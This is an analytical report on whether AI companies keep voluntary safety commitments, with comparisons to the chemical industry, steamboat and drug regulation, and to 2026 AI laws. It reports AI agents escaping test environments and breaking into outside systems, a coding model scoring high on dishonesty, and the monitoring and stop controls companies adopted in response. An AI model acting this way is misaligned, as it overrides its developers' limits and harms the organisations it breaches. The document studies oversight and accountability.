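xAI's framework of August 2025 set a numerical limit. It said that the company would deploy a model only if its rate of dishonesty on a test called MASK was below 50 percent. MASK first establishes what a model treats as true when nobody is putting pressure on it. It then gives the model a reason to say something else, such as a role as a company's spokesperson, and counts how often the model contradicts its earlier answer.

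Later that month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. According to xAI's own model card, the model's rate of dishonesty was 71.9 percent. The company said this was not a serious concern because it intended the model for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

xAI's explanation has some merit, because a programmer is unlikely to ask a coding tool to mislead the public on behalf of a company. But people also rely on such a tool to report truthfully whether its code works, and the framework's limit had no exception for coding models. xAI introduced the exception only when it had a finished model that failed the test, and it presented no evidence that dishonesty in a coding model is harmless. By this report's criteria for telling erosion from justified revision, xAI did not keep its commitment, though it publicly explained why.

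Outsiders could identify the breach only because xAI had published a precise limit and the score that exceeded it. If xAI had promised an "acceptable" level of honesty instead, nobody could have shown that the model fell short. Studies of whether companies keep their pledges will therefore tend to find more breaches among companies that make precise promises, even if companies that make vaguer ones behave worse.

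### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry has a longer record. In 1984, a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent by 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt from 1989.

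*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, describes the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not results. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company decided how much to reduce and how. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and nobody else had to check it, whereas the American nuclear industry's programme used outside inspections. The chemical industry's association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of the study. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

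AI companies' safety frameworks resemble these codes in that each company sets its own targets and mostly judges its own compliance.

King and Lenox (2000) set out two predictions about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. One was that it would work without penalties, because companies would feel ashamed in front of their peers, adopt new values and learn better methods from one another. The other was that polluters would join to improve their reputation and then do little. If outsiders could not tell which members were making an effort, membership would act as a "smoke screen" for those that were not.

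To find out, they compared members' plants with other American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which larger factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. They needed this comparison because the whole industry was becoming cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). If they had studied members alone, they would have found falling pollution and might have credited Responsible Care.

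Members' plants did not improve faster than the others, and King and Lenox found evidence that they improved more slowly. They measured each plant relative to others, so the result does not translate directly into tons of pollution. They concluded that industry self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Companies chose whether to join, which weakens this comparison. If those that joined were the ones that would find it hardest to reduce pollution, their plants might have improved slowly even without the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their method, instrumental variables, relies on something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other effect on the outcome. For each plant, they used characteristics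 of the same firm's other plants to predict membership. They then compared plants that differed in predicted membership but were otherwise statistically similar.

One study found that membership in a voluntary programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset three to four years of average reductions.

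The method would give a wrong answer if conditions at a firm's other plants affected pollution other than through the firm's membership of Responsible Care. For instance, a firm under pressure from regulators at one plant might move its dirtiest work to another, where pollution would rise whether or not the firm was a member. The emissions data also come from the companies themselves. Other economists have found that some voluntary programmes do reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe a substantial academic debate, in which these two studies of Responsible Care are among the most negative.

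### Do missing sanctions explain the result?

The lack of effective sanctions is a plausible explanation for Responsible Care's failure to reduce pollution in these studies. A member that did nothing kept its good name and faced almost no risk of expulsion, so both the expected penalty (pF) and the loss of reputation (R) in the earlier condition for keeping a promise, G < pF + R, were close to zero. But the programme had no effective sanctions at any point in the studies, so researchers could not compare it with the same programme under stricter enforcement. The results therefore do not show that penalties would have made it succeed.

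*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study by the same two economists, examined accidents at 2,963 chemical plants over the same years. They found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of roughly 69 percent. This complicates the earlier explanation, because the same programme seems to have reduced accidents without real penalties.

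One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment, stops its production and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm people living nearby. A company therefore has good reason to use what its peers teach it about preventing explosions. King and Lenox had allowed for this, since they expected members to share methods that also served the members' own interests. If so, voluntary promises work best when the company would bear much of the harm itself, and enforcement is most needed when the harm would fall on others.

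If the same holds for AI, developers are likely to keep promises to protect their model weights better than promises to prevent misuse, because the weights are valuable property and the victims of misuse are mostly strangers. The White House study gave model-weight security its lowest score, but it can't test this prediction because it measured what companies had published about their security, not whether anyone could steal the weights.

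The industry later added outside checks. Its trade association told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 it required every member to be independently certified, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme.

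The research on Responsible Care depended on a law passed by Congress that required factories to report their toxic emissions from 1987, which gave researchers figures for both members and non-members. AI researchers have no comparable register of harms or near misses that covers companies with and without pledges.

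## When accidents lead to stricter commitments

Accidents can also make safety commitments stricter. After a disaster, a disputed danger becomes harder to deny, and for a while politicians and executives may find it riskier to resist new rules than to accept them. Whether the new rules protect anyone depends on what they require and who enforces them, as two American cases illustrate.

### Steamboat boilers, 1824 to 1852

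In 1824 a boiler on the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour. Congress considered regulation but passed nothing, partly because many members doubted that the federal government could interfere with private property in this way. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, used federal money to find out why boilers burst, then drafted a bill based on its experiments. After the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing more than a hundred people, Congress passed its first steamboat safety law within three months.

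The 1838 law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but Congress left out the Institute's tests and didn't specify what an inspector should look for. Judges appointed the inspectors, and the owners paid them a fee for each inspection. Owners also had to employ skilled engineers, though no one defined what counted as skilled. If a boiler exploded, courts had to presume the owner was negligent, which mainly helped survivors and heirs.

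The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), reports that steamboat explosions continued, with about 70 between 1841 and 1848 killing some 625 people. Another run of disasters in the early 1850s led Congress to take up the issue again. In April 1852 the *Saluda* exploded in Missouri with a large party of Mormon migrants on board, and Congress passed a much stronger law that August.

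The 1852 law capped the working pressure of boilers on passenger steamers and required each boiler to withstand a yearly test with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Pilots and engineers needed licences, which inspectors could revoke. The inspectors now had salaries, and nine supervisors appointed by the president oversaw them.

Historians generally credit this law with a large fall in deaths from explosions on passenger steamers during the rest of the decade. However, the records are poor, and boilers might have improved somewhat anyway. Congress had exempted ferries, tugs and freight boats. The law also did not prevent the worst disaster, in April 1865, when the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed over a thousand people. The boat had a hastily patched boiler and was carrying more than 2,000 people, though it was meant for 376. Congress extended and strengthened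 the rules again in 1871.

It took 28 years and two laws after the Aetna explosion to get an effective rule. Both laws required inspections, but only the second gave inspectors a numerical standard for failing a boiler. It also meant they no longer depended on the owner for their fees.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children worldwide before the company withdrew it in Germany in late 1961.

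The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Congress had passed a drug safety law in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people. Under that law, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within a fixed period. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept objecting to the thalidomide application because she found the safety data inadequate. But the law hardly restricted experimental use, so the manufacturer still gave about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors.

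Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, and by the summer of 1962 his colleagues had greatly weakened his bill. On 15 July the Washington Post told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide. Congress then restored and added many safety provisions and passed the bill without a dissenting vote. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The final law left out the patent provisions Kefauver had wanted in order to lower prices.

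The new law required companies to prove through controlled studies that a drug worked, and to wait for the FDA to approve it. Previously, they could sell a drug if the agency did not object. Companies also had to report harmful effects and, with some exceptions, get patients' consent to experiments. The effectiveness requirement had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Kefauver's staff had wanted the requirement for other reasons, and the thalidomide scandal gave them the votes to pass it.

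The law also applied to drugs already on sale. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and found just over 1,000 of them ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments did more harm than good, because the number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year before 1962 to 16 afterwards. Defenders of the amendments reply that the decline had begun earlier and that many of the drugs that never reached the market would have had little value. The requirement to prove effectiveness has still lasted for more than sixty years. Companies cannot legally sell drugs without meeting it, and established companies have built their research around it.

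### When disasters change policy

A law followed in both the steamboat and thalidomide cases, so we can learn little from them about how often accidents lead to laws. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland looked at whole categories of disaster, comparing how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters focusing events, meaning sudden, fairly rare and harmful events that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time.

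The amount of damage explained only part of the difference. Earthquakes led to more discussion of prevention than hurricanes did, and Birkland's main explanation is that seismologists and engineers had organised to press for it. No comparable group pressed for preventing hurricane damage, so Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. The Exxon Valdez oil spill helped break a deadlock in Congress, which had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, a year after the tanker ran aground in Alaska. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 drew much attention, but supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already well organised and interpreted it in opposite ways. Congress passed little major legislation, although the regulator tightened many of its rules.

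In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland adds that a new policy doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster. Officials may adopt a solution they already favoured or copy somebody else's. He has also argued that organisations often publish "lessons learned" documents too soon to have learned much, and that these documents mainly serve to show that someone is doing something.

A change of government can also reverse reforms or restore them. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, killed 15 people. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued stricter rules on chemical accidents in January 2017, rescinded most of them in 2019 under a new administration, and restored many in 2024 under the next. One reason officials gave for the 2019 reversal was that federal investigators had attributed the fire to arson, though the stored fertiliser was just as explosive whatever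 started the fire.

Birkland's findings suggest that a disaster is most likely to produce a strong rule when an organised group already has a proposal ready and the opposition is weak or divided. Congress adopted only part of the draft that the Franklin Institute had ready in 1838, but most of the one that Kefauver's staff had ready in 1962.

### AI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, got out of companies' test environments. Agents from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that models from Anthropic also broke into outside organisations. Unlike the boiler explosions, these incidents killed nobody, but they were sudden and potentially very harmful, so they fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well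 enough.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then, according to Constantin, it had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new kind of monitoring for its most capable training runs. Automatic classifiers check everything the model generates and are meant to raise an alarm within half an hour, using roughly 20 percent more computing. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do, and so had not been monitoring it.

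Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after its own incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams had stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the reassigned teams had to meet certain security criteria before they could return.

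On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

OpenAI had another incident on 20 September, when a configuration error gave a model in training limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later statement by OpenAI. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. An OpenAI vice-president later told a committee of British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and had not progressed enough in alignment, or how closely its behaviour follows its developers'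 intentions. He cited the decision as evidence that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*.

The next day Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press and other outlets reported that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though an auditor could in principle check conduct that outsiders could not see before.

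### The November commitments

On the day of the Astra report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that structured safety documentation should be required before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear companies make. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and described its guidelines as initial.

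OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides safety measures into stages. During research, the company confines models to isolated environments. When its staff begin using a model, the company tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When the public gets access, the company adds protection against misuse. IT之家 reports that the environments for training frontier models no longer have live internet access, and that a new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety reviews would slow its releases.

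The summer's incidents happened during testing, so reviewing a model before public release would not have prevented them. Reviews at each stage address that gap.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept smaller research projects going, had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to require specially restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if it isn't satisfied by January.

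At the same time, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait to give researchers time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. The wait doesn't apply to security and safety work. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, adds that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models.

### What became of the embedded evaluators

Altman pledged in September to admit evaluators, and the agreements OpenAI reached on 16 November offer an early test of that pledge. They give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and some of OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will look for signs that a model could secretly work against its developers, METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, Transluce will study the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

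In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the four outside evaluators are well chosen and their work is worthwhile, but that their access falls well short of an employee's. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and Transluce's team for six weeks. Evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk to only some of its staff. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalls asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over access that Altman had already publicly promised.

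OpenAI might reasonably reply that this is only the first phase, and that someone with an employee's access could leak trade secrets. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. The accord is a looser standard than Altman's pledge, so an observer who compared the agreements only with the accord would miss the difference. If later phases don't widen the access, the pledge will have weakened within about two months of being made.

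METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, until the end of October. It had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed any material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reporting that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up its rivals. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 were in a weaker position, since they had no clear standard and little reason to offend the owners who paid them. But AI evaluators still depend on developers for access, and a company that disliked a report could choose another evaluator next time.

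### Recovery or voluntary gesture?

The more hopeful reading is that commitments can recover after eroding. The companies gave up things they wanted. OpenAI used a fifth more computing power to monitor its strongest models, lost weeks of training and dropped a release. Anthropic's delay did not depend on what its rivals did, although the company had written in February that it could not commit to strict safeguards on its own. Both companies had also received new evidence about the danger, which is the most important of the four tests for a change in either direction.

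A sceptic would say that the companies took these steps voluntarily and can end them whenever they like, and that outsiders can barely check them.

| Step | What outsiders can check | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Only the dates that OpenAI gives | Already over |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model is on sale | A decision by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Published reports, with redactions | The end of the pilot agreements |
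| White House Accord | Whatever the companies and auditors publish | A company's withdrawal, with no legal penalty |
| Anthropic's training delay | Anthropic's statements, including one to investors | Anthropic's judgement that its safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No outside check announced | A decision by Anthropic |

Tech Trenches, a sceptical software blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock listing, where it told investors that it had recently postponed training a new model for more than a month. The blogger thinks Anthropic was recycling a risk disclosure as publicity, but the disclosure also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and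 fines. However, securities law is meant to protect investors and would not stop Anthropic from ending the delay early.

### Investors and the delay

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. On the day the company announced the delay, the shares rose 15.9 percent and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). New shareholders might have been expected to react badly to the delay, particularly as the price had just dropped below the $83 offering price, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

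This doesn't show that investors reward caution, because they may have had other reasons to buy the stock. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which obliges many funds to buy it. The essay also described how Anthropic was replacing outside software with programs written with its own AI's help, and Mynavi News reports that shares in several software companies fell. Some investors may have bought Anthropic for that reason. A single day's trading can at most show that shareholders didn't regard a six-week delay as a disaster. If that holds for longer delays, keeping a safety promise costs a listed company less than its managers may fear.

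### How much the steps slow Anthropic down

The delay was small compared with the recent speedup in Anthropic's progress. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* At that speed, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 87 weeks (46 × 1.9). Anthropic didn't stop completely during the delay, because it continued research on its existing models.

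In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In that model, the 14-day wait delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period of rapid automation, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the model's estimates, since a delay can hurt a company's position in the race and still do little to slow the technology.

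The delay was also meant to improve security and alignment, so its value depends mainly on what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks spent protecting a model's weights could prevent a theft even if the model arrives only days later than it otherwise would have.

METR's finding also bears on Anthropic's safety framework, which imposes a duty to delay only for models above the threshold for automating AI research. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Anthropic has not said so. The policy's figure is twice the earlier pace, and 1.9 times is so close that measurement alone can't settle whether the company has crossed the threshold. Anthropic can delay a model voluntarily, as a precaution, without conceding that its framework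 requires the delay.

Meanwhile its rivals kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though it is a weak source because it is a repost on a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and updated versions of its strongest models on 9 November. These releases don't break any promise, because nobody had promised to stop. But they mean that the delay has not yet faced the pressure that the race models describe, in which a rival overtakes a company because that company was careful.

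Birkland's conditions for lasting reform are partly met. Organised groups have proposals ready, including Amodei's outline of a law, and some proposals go further than his by limiting the capabilities of every developer at once. But the opposition is strong. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejected it. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore support more restraint than the government has so far required of them, whereas the steamboat owners mostly resisted the rules Congress imposed.

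### Signs that the tightening will last

Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

Anthropic's training run is due to start in January 2027, after a six-week pause. If the company publishes the security and alignment targets it set for the pause, and an evaluator confirms that it met them, outsiders will know that the pause depended on results. If the company only announces that it is satisfied, they will not know whether it resumed because six weeks had been enough or because the time was up.

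The 14-day wait would be firmer if Anthropic wrote it into its Responsible Scaling Policy, where any later change would be on record, and let an evaluator see the records of which projects used a new model. Amodei says he hopes to formalise these steps over time. The wait will also become harder to keep. METR learned of three internal models whose training Anthropic had completed between July and October, or roughly one every six weeks. If a model that advances the frontier appears that often, a 14-day wait takes up a third of the time before the next one, and if AI shortens the interval to three weeks, it takes up two thirds. Anthropic would then have the most reason to abandon the wait when AI was doing most of the work of building its successors.

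OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework will matter more than the company's November statements. It should say whether a training run must stop if the safety case is inadequate, and who decides. It should also keep the commitment to halt development above the "Critical" threshold. The evaluators' pilots end in early 2027 or soon after. People will then see whether OpenAI renews them, gives evaluators more access and lets at least one of them check whether the company keeps its promises. If an evaluator published a report that embarrassed OpenAI and then got another contract, that would be strong evidence of independence.

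The hardest test of stricter commitments is whether they last through a long period without accidents. NASA's reforms after the Challenger accident weakened during a long run of safe flights, when budgets were tight and customers were waiting. AI companies will also be tempted to relax their commitments after a year or two without an incident, perhaps when a rival is ahead and their share price is falling. OpenAI's monitoring will be worth watching then, because it uses computing power that the company could otherwise sell or use for training, and because it will look less necessary with each month that passes without an alarm.

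## Laws that hold developers to their commitments

A law can keep a safeguard in place after the company that promised it has lost interest. How well it does so depends largely on who writes the standard it enforces. In the United States, developers mostly write that standard themselves. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

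### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's *SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must address. They include the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased model weights, its use of outside assessors, and the dangers of models that only its employees use. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each one, but the law does not set an acceptable level of risk or specify which safeguards are adequate.

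Once the framework is public, the company must follow it. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. Employees who assess these risks can report violations to the attorney general. An employer accused of punishing an employee for reporting must show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it had independent reasons.

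A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't define a material modification, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. It also sets no standard for the justification and doesn't require anyone to approve the change. A company could also apply a weaker rule for up to 30 days before publishing it.

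Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. But most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The July 2026 break-ins by AI agents hurt nobody, so they would count only if a model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that clearly raised the risk of a catastrophe.

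The penalty is small for these companies. The hypothetical developer in the section on formal models, which would earn $1 billion a week from a new model, would need about ten minutes to earn enough to pay the maximum fine for one violation. A court might count many violations, and being sued by the state would damage a company's reputation, but the fine alone would not deter such a company.

An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a separate California Legislature analysis.

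### Anthropic's two documents

SB 53 requires a company to keep a commitment only until the company rewrites it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

One reason the law did not protect the commitment is that the commitment was in a document the law did not require Anthropic to follow. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic explained on 19 December 2025 how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic had written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain "our voluntary safety policy". The duties to follow a published framework and to justify changes to it therefore applied to the compliance framework.

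The other reason is that the result would probably have been the same if Anthropic had submitted the Responsible Scaling Policy instead. The law would have required it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it published both anyway. When Anthropic released the compliance framework, it said the law ensured that commitments like these "can't be abandoned quietly later". That is accurate, because the law requires a company to announce certain changes, but the company can still make them.

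SB 53 also prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives voluntary policies some legal force. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy while secretly ignoring it, the attorney general might have a case. A company therefore takes less legal risk by openly repealing a promise than by breaking it.

The law also makes the replacement for the pause commitment look a little less generous. Williams and Freund note that the information in Anthropic's new Risk Reports seems broadly consistent with what California and the European Union already expect companies to report to officials. But Anthropic publishes its reports, while California keeps the summaries it receives confidential.

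In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher criticises the two-document arrangement on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes in companies' safety policies. She says the compliance framework is much thinner than the voluntary policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. She thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because it is so easy to follow.

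A reasonable argument for having two documents is that if a company could be fined for missing any target in its most ambitious policy, its lawyers would advise it to set easier targets. The separate document lets Anthropic promise more in public than the law requires, but it also means that the state cannot enforce most of those extra promises.

Gallagher describes two other cases from February 2026 in which compliance depended largely on how a company interpreted its own rules. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as "High" in cybersecurity, without some misalignment safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini and at first relied on Gemini 3 Pro's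 safety evaluations, although the new mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google later said it had done more tests.

SB 53 would not easily settle either dispute. A court would have to interpret OpenAI's wording, presumably long after the release. Google's case would depend on whether it had "substantially modified" its model, and the law requires each developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that.

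### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have set a minimum standard that a company could not remove by editing its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the prohibition and make other amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The act still goes further than California's in some respects. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

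Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, a measure California considered and dropped. Auditors could check whether a company ran the tests it promised. But if they judge a company only against its own framework, it can pass by promising less. Gallagher contrasts this with financial auditing, where listed companies must follow accounting standards written by an independent board that a federal regulator oversees.

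The European Union's AI Act goes further, placing special duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Because the act itself imposes them, a company that weakens its own framework must still meet them.

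The act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail and offers companies a way to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

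A signatory that amends its safety framework must log what it changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the change. It must keep the framework at least up to the state of the art, so the minimum should rise as the industry's methods improve. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. A form of Anthropic's pause commitment therefore survives in Europe, although Anthropic still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, which the AI Office can find inadequate.

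Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can check the company | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The attorney general, by going to court | $1 million per violation |
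| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The AI Office, by demanding documents or testing the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |

For the hypothetical developer with revenue of $1 billion a week, the maximum European fine would be about $1.6 billion. It would gain $8 billion by releasing its model eight weeks early, so the fine would not deter it by itself. The power to withdraw a model matters more, because withdrawal can take away part of the gain.

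Of these laws, only the EU's sets a minimum for the safeguards themselves. That minimum is vague, so its strength will depend on how the Commission decides actual cases, and the Commission has had its powers for only four months. The American laws set a minimum for disclosure. In California, a company must report incidents and obey the ban on false statements, however it rewrites its framework.

Some people think it is too early for legislators to be more precise. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's view that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, and favours a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways of achieving them. No such system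 exists yet for AI.

### Binding rules weaken too

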